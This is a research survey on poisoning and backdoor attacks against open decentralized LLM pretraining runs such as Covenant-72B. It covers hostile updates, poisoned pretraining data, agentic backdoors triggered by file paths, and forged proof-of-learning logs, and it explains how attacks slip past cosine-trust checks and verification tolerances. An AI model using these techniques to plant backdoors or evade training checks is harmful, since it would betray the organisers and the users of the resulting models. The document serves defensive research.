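The server rescales each participant's update to the length of its own update and weights it by trust. In tests on six datasets, models trained this way with many hostile participants were as good as models trained by plain averaging without an attack.

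But an update can match the reference and still contain a backdoor. Suppose honest updates have a cosine of 0.60 with the server's. An attacker computes an honest update and adds a backdoor component half as long, at right angles to both the honest update and the server's. The cosine falls only to 0.60/√1.25, or 0.54, so the attacker keeps nine-tenths of an honest participant's trust. The rescaling shrinks the backdoor component slightly but doesn't remove it. Bhagoji and colleagues beat a simpler check against clean data in much the same way, by training the update to pass the check and plant the backdoor at the same time.

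Defenders can also inspect the finished model. Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers, looks for a small pattern that makes the model assign any picture to one class. Bagdasaryan and colleagues object that it works only for pixel patterns and a limited number of classes, while their backdoors used ordinary sentences and a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, in case the backdoor depends on them. It requires clean data representative of all participants, which a federated server usually lacks, and attackers who expect pruning can train the backdoor to survive it. Visual explanations of the model's decisions didn't help Bhagoji and colleagues detect poisoning, because the pictures for a poisoned model and an honestly trained one were nearly identical.

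*Attack of the Tails* also proves that checking a network for any departure from the correct behaviour is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. A defender may still find a carelessly made backdoor, because the proof covers only the worst case.

### What changes in an open run

The organiser of an open run can build a large reference set from public text and use it to measure small changes in loss precisely, so it doesn't have to tolerate a gap close to the 10% that Bhagoji and colleagues allowed. That would make malicious updates harder to disguise. But public text isn't necessarily clean, and even a perfectly clean set tests only the behaviour that its text triggers.

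Hidden behaviour is easier to defend against when participants' data is similar. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that attackers had to amplify their updates more when the data was more alike. Similar data also lets the organiser clip updates to a shorter length. Bagdasaryan and colleagues declined to set the limit at the median length because this greatly reduced accuracy on their varied data, whereas Covenant-72B was trained successfully with update lengths adjusted to the median.

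The organiser of an open run can also check an odd update by giving the same text to someone else, which a federated server can't do. If the second update looks equally odd, the text is probably the cause. Without this check, a defence may reject honest updates. In *Attack of the Tails*, Krum never chose honest participants who had correctly labelled Southwest planes, because their updates looked as strange as the attacker's.

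Open runs also give attackers some advantages. A participant may be able to contribute for weeks and keep renewing a backdoor, whereas a phone in federated learning can't choose when the server selects it. One participant in 20 is 5% of the run, the share at which some backdoors survived clipping and noise in tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. An attacker can also use published pseudo-gradients to see which weights honest participants barely change, and the Neurotoxin attack relies on that information.

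Sparse updates weakened Neurotoxin but did not stop it when Zhang and colleagues tested a server that applied only the largest entries of the combined update. In Covenant-72B, however, participants chose which entries of their own updates to send, so a dishonest one could still target the weights that honest updates barely change.

Searching the finished language model for triggers is far harder than searching a classifier with ten classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible three-token phrases. Trying them all would take about four years at a million tests a second, and the organiser would still have to recognise the bad response. A trigger can also be longer, or be a topic instead of an exact phrase.

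If someone discovers a trigger, the organiser can use stored updates to look for whoever planted it. A compressed Covenant-72B update takes about 2 gigabytes, so all the updates would fit in roughly 180 terabytes. The organiser could rebuild earlier versions of the model, find when the behaviour appeared, and test the updates from those rounds one at a time. A backdoor that several participants built up slowly would be harder to trace.

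These experiments don't show whether later honest training would remove a backdoor from a large language model. The longest-lived backdoor in the table lasted 235 rounds, which would be about three and a half days of Covenant-72B's training, or 4% of the run. But a round in that experiment covered the posts of ten Reddit users, while a Covenant-72B round covered about 200 million tokens. Training on more text per round should erase more of the backdoor, at least if the text contains the trigger or something like it. If the trigger is made up, honest participants have no examples that would correct the backdoor, although their updates may still disrupt it by accident.

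An organiser could run the last stretch of training on trusted machines only. For Covenant-72B, the last 4% of the run would take about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly four-fifths of the computation used to train Pluralis-8B. This would keep attackers out of the final rounds, when a backdoor has the least time to fade, but it would not reliably remove one planted earlier. Zhang and colleagues found that backdoors lasted much longer in GPT-2 than in the small next-word model. GPT-2 was the largest model they attacked, with 120 million parameters, one six-hundredth as many as Covenant-72B.

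## Whether poisoning results from small models hold for large language models

Most experiments on hostile updates used models hundreds or thousands of times smaller than Covenant-72B. A larger model might be harder to backdoor because it trains on far more clean text, which dilutes the attacker's contribution. But it can also store more rare associations and learns them from fewer examples, which might make it easier to backdoor.

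Researchers have poisoned the pretraining data of models with up to 13 billion parameters, and diluting the poison with clean data protected those models surprisingly little. Others have sent hostile updates during fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. No one seems to have published an attempt to plant a backdoor in a large model by sending hostile updates during pretraining, although this is the main concern for an open run.

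### The gap in scale

The two largest models in the table come from fine-tuning studies, *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* and *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025).

| Work | Model and parameters | Participants | Hostile share | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues | Image classifier, about 1 million | 51 | About 20% | Sabotage |
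| Bagdasaryan and colleagues | Next-word model, 10 million | 100 per round | 1% | Backdoor |
| Gorbunov and colleagues | ALBERT-large, 18 million | 16 | 44% | Sabotage of pretraining |
| *Neurotoxin* | GPT-2, 120 million | 10 per round in the main language tests | 10% | Backdoor |
| *SENTINEL* | Llama-3, 600 million | 8 for each group of layers | 25%, not all active at once | Sabotage of pretraining |
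| *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* | Llama-2 and Qwen3, 7 and 8 billion | 16 | 6% | Backdoor in fine-tuning |
| Cheng and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 8 | 12.5% | Backdoor in fine-tuning |

The participant numbers and hostile shares are close to those of an open run, but the models are much smaller. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their next-word model from scratch, as in an open run, but Covenant-72B has 7,200 times as many parameters.

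### Poisoned text in pretraining

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. (This Zhang is not the lead author of *Neurotoxin*.) For each attack, 0.1% of the tokens came from made-up chats in which the assistant behaved as the attacker wanted. The researchers then trained the models as chatbots on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers.

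| Attack | Needs a trigger? | Intended behaviour | Effect after chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Yes | Produce gibberish | Gibberish for up to 100% of prompts |
| Context extraction | Yes | Repeat the private text in the prompt | Above 1 billion parameters, leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Jailbreak | Yes | Comply with harmful requests | No measurable loss of safety |
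| Belief manipulation | No | Favour one product, or assert a false fact | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Without the trigger, models poisoned with the denial-of-service attack were indistinguishable from clean ones. The attack was about as effective at a poisoning rate of 0.01% as at 0.1%, and it still had a clear effect at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

All of these models were trained on the same amount of text, about 5% of the full training set for the OLMo models they were modeled on. In practice, developers train larger models on more text, so a fixed percentage of poison means more poisoned documents for a larger model. An attacker with a fixed number of documents might therefore have less influence on a larger model.

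Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for compute-efficient training. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents regardless of model size, and trained 72 models in all.

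Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a made-up tag and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues tested the backdoor by adding the tag to 300 ordinary prompts and measuring how much the perplexity of the model's output rose. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training.

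Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion one.

Souly and colleagues also resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after three invented Latin-sounding words. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. But the model needed more examples when many of them were in the same batch. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned text, though they haven't tested this separately.

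### What later training removes

A backdoor that works at the end of pretraining may not reach users. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia model on clean text, the backdoor faded slowly over thousands of steps. Simulated safety training then cut its success rate almost to zero in 250 steps. The safety examples were German questions with English answers, so they trained the model directly against the planted behaviour.

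The same pattern may explain why the jailbreak in the table disappeared. Safety training largely teaches models to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the jailbreak taught. Ordinary chatbot training rarely covers responding with gibberish after a strange string, so it is less likely to remove that backdoor.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. When a trigger appeared, the agent was supposed to download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker could put on a web page. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could turn up on a victim's machine without the attacker's help.

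The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning, all on clean data. The table shows how often at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the malicious command.

| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Measuring success over 32 attempts makes the attack look stronger than measuring it over one. An average success rate of only 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7% figure. But an attacker who reaches many users gets many attempts.

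These results came from documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note describing a routine software fix. Made-up chats demonstrating the behaviour worked far less well, reaching 3.2% with the file path in the largest model. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean chats overwrite a pattern of response more easily than they overwrite a "fact" the model has learned.

They also tried 2,500 poisoned documents with the rare string in the 4-billion-parameter model. After all the later training, the command appeared for 1.4% of prompts. By their stated rate, those documents held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than Souly and colleagues' 250 longer ones. A similar amount of poison reliably produced gibberish before later training but rarely produced a specific command after it, so an auditor can't rely on 250 documents as a general threshold for backdoors.

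### Whether larger models are more vulnerable

In Hu and colleagues' tests, larger models were easier to backdoor. But in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept less of a different poisoned behaviour after clean fine-tuning. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The bias was about equally strong at every size after pretraining. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, and the two largest kept less than 15%.

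Graf and colleagues planted a general preference with no trigger, which clean fine-tuning may weaken even if the fine-tuning data never mentions either company. They trained their larger models on more text at the same poison rate, so those models received more poison in total but retained less of its effect. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens. Whether size helps the attacker seems to depend on the planted behaviour and on the later training. Neither study tested models with more than 4 billion parameters.

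Sabotage through bad data follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training text and measured the relative rise Δ in perplexity on clean text:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Both C and the exponent a grew with model size. A larger C means more damage, but because ε is less than 1, a larger exponent means less damage when poison is rare, so the finding doesn't show that larger models suffer more from small amounts of bad text. General damage did depend on the poisoned fraction, whereas the success of Souly and colleagues' backdoors depended mostly on the number of poisoned documents.

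### One participant's share of Covenant-72B

A participant in an open run handles far more text than these attacks needed. According to Lidin and colleagues, each Covenant-72B participant trained on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens in each of 30 inner steps:

192 × 2,048 × 30 = 11,796,480 tokens per round

| Amount of text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents | 420,000 |
| One participant, one round | 11.8 million |
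| An average round of 16.9 participants | 199 million |
| 0.001% of Covenant-72B's training text | 11 million |
| 0.1% of Covenant-72B's training text | 1.1 billion |
| One participant present for the whole run | 65 billion |

The 250 documents would take up 3.6% of the text one participant trains on in a round. A participant who trained on nothing else could go through them 28 times in one round, which lasts about 20 minutes. In a run this long, the lowest poisoning rate at which Zhang and colleagues saw a clear effect would also amount to slightly less than one participant's text for a round. To reach their main rate of 0.1%, one participant would have to train only on poisoned text for 93 rounds, or about 33 hours.

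But these figures overstate the threat from someone who only poisons data. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the model kept the full change from each training step, and the next step built on it. In Covenant-72B, each participant trains its own copy of the model for 30 steps, and averaging then passes on about a seventeenth of the resulting change to the shared model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that poisoned data had no effect in a single round unless the attacker also scaled up the update.

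An attacker can repeat the attack, though. Suppose the attacker trains its copy all the way to the backdoored model in every round, and nobody else's training undoes the change. Each merge then moves the shared model one seventeenth of the remaining distance. The shared model covers about half the distance after 12 rounds, or four hours, and 95% after 50 rounds, or 18 hours. In real training, honest updates may erase part of the change, and Covenant-72B's compression may delay or drop some of it.

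Covenant-72B also made poisoning harder by using Gauntlet's check that participants train on their assigned data. A participant who trained only on poison would probably fail the check, but one who spent 3.6% of its tokens on poison and the rest on its assigned data would probably pass. The check therefore limits how much poison a participant can add, but it doesn't rule out an attack of the size that Souly and colleagues tested.

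The experiments also stopped at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens. Covenant-72B has more than five times as many parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. The number of poisoned documents needed barely changed across the sizes tested, so a sudden jump at larger sizes is unlikely but possible.

In other ways the comparison understates the threat, because a participant can do more than add documents. It can train on the same poisoned text repeatedly, choose its own learning rate, or compute an update that plants the backdoor directly. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for an 80% success rate from 90 to 20. Covenant-72B adjusts the sizes of updates, which would limit how much a participant could gain from a higher learning rate.

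A participant also chooses when to attack. In a fine-tuning test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, poison at the end of training had no effect when the learning rate had fallen close to zero. Someone who poisons web pages can't control the learning rate when the model trains on them. A participant can ignore the schedule and send a larger update, but it would stand out more at that stage because honest participants' updates have shrunk.

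Getting text into a public corpus is also harder than joining an open run, where participants skip the corpus's filters entirely. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on a random web page would end up in training data. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those survived filtering, which gives 0.13% overall. An outsider would need to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. Even 250 comments may not be enough, since the test comments averaged 37.5 words and Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

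### Hostile updates in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning studies have tested hostile updates on models as large as those in open runs, but participants usually train only an adapter and leave the original weights frozen. For a block of 8,192 by 8,192 weights, a rank-16 adapter has 262,144 numbers in two thin tables, compared with 67 million in the block. Training so few numbers makes it practical to fine-tune a 72-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning is also much shorter than pretraining, so there is less honest training that could erase a backdoor.

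Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 72B with eight participants representing government agencies with different kinds of text. One participant tried to plant a backdoor. Under federated averaging and two related methods, the backdoor's success rate rose to about 90% within 40 rounds, while the model's MMLU score stayed near its starting level of 85.8%. One participant in eight can therefore backdoor a model of Covenant-72B's size during fine-tuning, at least when nobody checks the updates.

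In FLock, the system the paper tests, validators put down deposits and score the participants' work. The backdoor's success rate stayed near zero for 200 rounds. This is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks, because the paper names neither the trigger nor the test that exposed the attacker, and a backdoor that leaves performance intact shouldn't be visible to validators who score performance. The comparison also left out robust aggregation rules, and two of the four authors work for the company behind FLock. The paper's headline figure, a 68% reduction in attack success, refers to attempts to talk the finished model into harmful answers, not to backdoors.

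*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, from September 2026, explains its defence in much more detail. Sixteen participants exchanged adapters directly with their neighbours, and one attacker tried to make everyone's model refuse requests containing a trigger word. For the first 12 rounds, the honest participants' models looked almost the same as they would have without an attack. Then the backdoor spread quickly, and the worst-affected honest model refused up to 78% of requests containing the trigger word. An organiser who tests only the early rounds could miss such an attack.

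The defence, CHORUS, tests how an adapter behaves instead of comparing its weights with those of other adapters. A participant picks its own probe word and gives the adapter an example in which a request containing that word is refused. A backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one, even though the probe word isn't the attacker's trigger. Everyone who received the adapter votes on whether to reject it. A second test collects refusals the adapter may have memorised and measures how much an example changes its tendency to produce them.

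In the main setting, the two tests missed 10% and 8% of the attacker's updates when used alone, and none when used together. CHORUS cut the attack's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and wrongly rejected at most 4.7% of honest adapters. A competing method based on the direction and signs of the updates rejected more than a third of the honest ones and missed up to a quarter of the attacker's.

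An organiser of a pretraining run couldn't adopt CHORUS unchanged. Its tests look for refusals, but a backdoor might instead produce false facts or malicious commands. The tests also need a model that already follows instructions and examples, and a model early in pretraining does neither reliably. An open run could still use the basic idea of running each update and looking at the model's behaviour.

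Attackers may also adapt to whatever the defence measures. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (2026) assumes attackers who deliberately keep their adapters close to the current shared one. This is a more demanding assumption than a single attacker who sends the same kind of backdoored adapter every round.

Recent work on sabotage gives organisers a reason to test defences at scale before relying on them. In *FedLNS* (2026), participants trained a GPT-style model on Wikipedia text divided evenly among them, much as an open run would divide it.

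| Combining rule | No hostile participants | 20% hostile | 40% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7.13 | 7.23 | 7.37 |
| Limit on update length | 7.50 | 7.59 | 7.89 |
| Median | 7.30 | 7.28 | 7.47 |
| Trimmed mean | 7.12 | 7.25 | 7.43 |
| Multi-Krum | 7.12 | 7.19 | 7.28 |

The limit on update length did worse than plain averaging in every column, so a poorly chosen limit can do more harm than the attack it is meant to stop. Multi-Krum did best under attack, but a loss of 7.13 corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,250, so the model had barely learned to predict text. The ranking could easily change in a model that works well.

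### The case nobody seems to have tested

The table gives the largest models for which these studies report results.

| | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data | Backdoor: 13 billion parameters (Souly and colleagues) | Backdoor: Llama-3.1 8B, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose size is not public (Souly and colleagues) |
| Hostile updates | Backdoor: 10 million (Bagdasaryan and colleagues); sabotage: 600 million (*SENTINEL*) | Backdoor: 72 billion (Cheng and colleagues) |

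*SENTINEL* comes closest to an attack on a large pretraining run, but its attackers tried to damage the model rather than plant a backdoor, and each participant held only some of the layers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) plants a backdoor from one group of layers, but in a model that had already finished pretraining.

Results from related settings make a successful attack plausible. A large model can learn a hidden association from very little text during pretraining, and one participant's backdoor can survive averaging in a 72-billion-parameter model during fine-tuning. An attacker in an open training run would need both effects in the same run. The planted change would also have to survive compression and limits on update size, then persist through hundreds of billions of tokens of honest training.

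Testing this would take far less computation than training Covenant-72B did. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than Covenant-72B used in two rounds. A researcher could divide that work among 20 simulated participants, make one of them hostile, and compare the effects of poisoned data and crafted updates. A full-size test could start from one of the intermediate versions that Lidin and colleagues released, much as Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia. Simulating 100 rounds would take about 2% of the original computation, plus some initial rounds without an attack to rebuild the participants' private optimiser states and buffers.

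Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own training runs to learn how long they last. In an open run, a trusted participant could do this through its updates, for example by teaching the model to answer a made-up phrase with a made-up word. The organiser would then find out whether its checks detected the updates and how many rounds of honest training it took to remove the response.

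## Proof of learning and the attacks that spoofed it

The defences described so far judge an update by its size, its direction or its effect on the model. An organiser could instead ask participants for evidence that they did the assigned training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a log of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and the data used between them. A verifier can repeat parts of the training and check whether they produce the same weights.

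Jia and colleagues intended the logs for two uses. A company whose finished model was stolen could show that it had trained the model by producing a log that the thief could not. A model's owner could also use logs to check training done on other people's machines. An open run needs the second use, but most later attacks and repairs concern the first.

### How the log works

During training, the trainer records:

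1. the weights, every k steps
2. which training examples went into each batch, in order
3. a hash of those examples, so that nobody can swap them later
4. the settings, such as the learning rate and the optimiser.

The trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp. A thief therefore can't copy the log and claim to have had it first.

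The verifier first checks that the starting weights look random. In Jia and colleagues' image classifiers, between one and seven training steps were enough, on average, to make the weights fail this test. A model that started from an earlier model needs that model's log too. The verifier then picks some segments of the log, loads the checkpoint Wₜ at the start of each one, and repeats its k steps to get W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the segment if

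distance(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ

where δ is the tolerance.

The scheme relies on training being easier to run forwards than backwards. A thief who has only the finished weights would have to find earlier weights that lead to them, and each backward step takes at least one gradient computation. Jia and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that working backwards always takes at least as much computation as training.

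### Why the verifier needs a tolerance

Two honest runs of the same steps rarely give identical weights, because hardware and software introduce tiny numerical differences. Jia and colleagues measured how these differences grow in a CIFAR10 classifier trained for 78,000 steps. They expressed the error as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The error was 0.001 after repeating a single step and 0.955 after repeating the whole run, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an unrelated model would be. Software settings meant to remove randomness still left an error of 0.569 and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point.

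The verifier therefore repeats short segments of training and sets the tolerance δ above the error expected from honest training but below the distance between unrelated models. That range is wide, and a loose tolerance makes proofs easier to forge.

### Why checking the largest updates seemed enough

Suppose a thief trains a new model for a few steps to get a log with a genuine random start, trains the stolen model a little further to get a log with a genuine ending, and joins the two. Only the step at the join is false. A verifier who checked 200 of the 78,000 steps at random would have a one in 390 chance of finding it.

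But the false step jumps between two unrelated models, so it is much larger than any honest step. Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the largest updates in each epoch (one full pass through the data). With one check in each of 200 epochs, the verifier would find the false step every time.

They also noticed that a forger who knows the verifier checks the Q largest updates per epoch can make Q genuine updates with a huge learning rate and fake the rest. To counter this, they suggested checking more updates, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy during training.

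### The spoofs

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, were the first to forge logs that passed verification and took less computation to produce than training. (Rui Zhang, the lead author, is neither of the Zhangs cited earlier.) Their forger makes up a series of checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, each within δ of the next. It then alters the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, until training on them hardly changes the model's weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights stay close to the segment's first checkpoint, which is also close to the second, so the segment passes.

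On CIFAR10, forged logs of about 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed verification and took less time to produce than honest training. A faster version of the attack raised the upper limit to 6,000 steps. The range was much narrower on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where the first version worked only between 1,300 and 1,700 steps. The attack also worked on ten classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

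The attack works only if the forger can alter the data. Jia and colleagues allowed this in their threat model, apparently without expecting it to help a forger. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who already has the dataset can easily defeat the attack by checking the images against it.

All seven researchers who proposed proof of learning then joined Congyu Fang in attacking it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that Zhang and colleagues' attack on CIFAR-100 relied on a loose tolerance and 100 steps between checkpoints. The verifier controls both, and the attack failed when both were cut to a tenth.

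Their own attacks needed less computation and were harder to avoid. In one, the forger records a learning rate close to zero. The verifier's weights barely move and the made-up checkpoints barely differ from one another, so the gap between the verifier's weights and the checkpoints falls below δ whatever the data. This attack needs no training and was more than 40 times faster than the earlier one. It passed on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 even when the verifier repeated every segment, because a single fixed tolerance was too loose for very small updates.

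The other attack used the weakness that Jia and colleagues had pointed out. The verifier checked only the five largest updates per epoch, so the forger made five large, genuine updates, which the verifier picked every time, and fabricated the rest.

Fang and colleagues failed to forge a log made up entirely of valid training steps. They tried to steer a new model towards the stolen weights by choosing which examples to train on, but in their tests no single example moved it closer. Artificial data didn't work either. These failures are encouraging, but they don't prove that such a forgery is impossible.

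### Repairs

Fang and colleagues proposed a tolerance that shrinks with the update. If g is the change in weights recorded in the log and g′ is the change the verifier gets, the verifier accepts when

‖g − g′‖ < α × min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

With α = 1, this rule rejected both the near-zero learning rate and Zhang and colleagues' attack. An honest model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual still passed in all five trials. But the rule does not address decoy updates, and Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody could yet prove any version of the scheme secure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, still lists resistance to forged proofs as a task for future work.

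Random selection deals with decoys, provided that the trainer commits to the log before learning which segments the verifier will check. In *SciCheck* (2026), by Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, the trainer publishes one hash covering all of an epoch's checkpoints. A random number that did not exist until then selects the segments. If a share s of the segments is fabricated and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least

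1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

The verifier needs 29 checks to have a 95% chance of catching someone who fabricated 10% of the segments, and 299 checks if they fabricated 1%. The formula behind these numbers roughly matched the measured results, but the models had no more than 500,000 parameters. The system also compared gradient statistics with those of an honest run. This failed to detect forgers who replayed genuine statistics, so only repeating the training caught them.

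Repeating a small sample of the training is fairly quick. In *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024), checking 50 of 1,000 epochs took 6.1% of the original training time. Of the attacks tested, only partial fabrication ever succeeded. By the formula above, 50 random checks would have a 99.5% chance of catching someone who fabricated 10% of the epochs, but only a 39% chance of catching someone who fabricated 1%.

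### Proving which data produced the weights

A valid log may still list the wrong training data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) showed that different batches can produce almost the same update, so a trainer might replace a batch of forbidden data with a harmless one in the log. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing substitutions often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than the numerical noise in honest training. A verifier who measures that noise and sets the tolerance accordingly would detect these substitutions.

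In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) sought a way for an auditor to confirm that a given dataset produced a given model, even if a dishonest trainer had plenty of computing power to devote to deception. Proof of learning, by contrast, only has to make forgery take more computation than training.

Their first tool computes a random seed from a hash of the whole dataset. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of the data changes both, so the trainer can't adjust individual examples to fit weights it already has.

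The second tool relies on a model's brief memory of what it has just seen. For a piece of text d and weights W, they define memorisation as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

This jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on d, then gradually fades. Choi and colleagues tested it on GPT-2, trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, where the pattern was clearer in larger models. Sampling 1% of the data was enough, and the new tests took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

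| Deception | Result |
|---|---|
| Joining two training runs | Detected, because the weights jump and the model has no memory of the earlier text |
| Making up checkpoints between two real ones | Detected, because they show no memory of the text they supposedly came from |
| Skipping some of the data | Flagged even when only 5% was missing, but confirming it requires repeating the segment |
| Adding a lot of undisclosed data | Missed by the memorisation test, but detected by repeating the right segment |
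| Adding a little data to a few segments | Likely to be missed |
| Making a small direct change to the weights | Missed |

Training on extra data moves the weights further than usual, which helps the auditor choose which segment of training to repeat. A trainer can hide this by skipping an equal amount of the declared data. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect backdoors planted through a few extra examples or a small change to the weights.

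Gauntlet's comparison of assigned and random text works on a similar principle and also fails to detect extra data. Choi and colleagues also found that memorisation seemed weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate is low, so this kind of check may be least reliable in the final rounds.

### What an open run prevents

In an ownership dispute, the forger knows the finished weights and can make up almost everything that led to them. A participant in an open run has far less freedom, because the organiser supplies the starting weights, the text, its order and the learning rate, and nobody yet knows the final model. The table covers the case where a validator repeats some of the work with its own copy of the text.

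| Attack | Does it still work in an open run? |
|---|---|
| Joining two runs, or starting suspiciously close to the finished weights | No, because every round starts from the shared weights |
| Altering the training data | No, because the validator uses the assigned text |
| Recording a near-zero learning rate | No, if the organiser sets the rate and the tolerance shrinks with the update |
| Making large decoy updates | No, if the validator chooses at random after participants submit their work |
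| Fabricating a few rounds | Yes, if none of those rounds is checked |
| Making changes smaller than the tolerance | Yes |

A fixed tolerance needs care in the third row, because learning rates usually fall towards the end of a run and honest updates shrink as a result. A tolerance set early on could eventually be larger than a whole honest update, and a participant who sent only zeros would then pass.

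The organiser also doesn't know a participant's full starting state. In Covenant-72B, each participant kept its own optimiser state and a buffer of unsent changes. An attacker could put a malicious change into that buffer and train honestly from there. A validator who accepted the buffer would reproduce the malicious update exactly.

Jia and colleagues' requirement that every starting point have its own log suggests a solution. Participants could publish a hash of their private state at the end of each round, and the validator could require the next round to start from that state. The attacker would then have to cheat in an earlier round to alter the buffer, and a random check of that round could catch the cheating.

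Timing is harder to solve. An owner can keep a log for years and produce it in a dispute, but an open run has to accept or reject an update within minutes. To repeat a Covenant-72B round, the validator would need the two running averages and the buffer, which amount to three numbers per parameter. At 16 bits each, these would take nearly nine hours to upload at 110 megabits per second. The run would have merged about 25 more rounds by then, so the check would come too late to keep a bad update out, though it could still justify banning the participant.

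Checking updates by repeating the training also conflicts with letting participants improve on their instructions. Lidin and colleagues point out that existing research on proof of learning does not consider participants who do more than the prescribed training, for example by using extra data. Gauntlet is meant to reward such improvements, but a validator who repeated only the assigned steps would get a different result and might reject the update.

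### Small deviations inside the tolerance

A participant who does all the assigned training can still add a malicious change smaller than the tolerance. This saves no computation, so it is useless to a free rider, but it suits someone planting a backdoor. In earlier experiments, backdoors with rare triggers needed only small updates, and honest training did little to correct them.

The change can also build up. Suppose the tolerance is 1% of an honest update's length and an attacker adds that much in the same direction every round. After 100 rounds, the total equals one malicious update of normal size.

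| Tolerance, as a share of an honest update's length | Rounds needed to match one malicious update of normal size | Time at Covenant-72B's pace |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 3.5 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 35 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 15 days |

These figures assume that honest training does not undo any of the change. In a run of about 5,500 rounds, like Covenant-72B's, even a tolerance of 0.1% would allow the equivalent of five malicious updates.

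Fang and colleagues' repair is far too loose for this purpose. With α = 1, an attacker can add a perpendicular change almost as long as the honest update, and the result still passes. That tolerance was strict enough to expose forgers who had done no training, but an attacker who did train could still include a large backdoor component in the update, so an organiser would need a much smaller α.

The lower limit on α depends on numerical noise. If the validator checked one honest participant per round and wrongly rejected one in 1,000, it would make five or six false accusations over 5,500 rounds. Participants with different hardware would probably need a looser tolerance. Psyche, the Nous Research network behind Consilience, uses similarity thresholds and faces the same trade-off. The tolerance can be zero only if the validator can reproduce the participant's arithmetic exactly.

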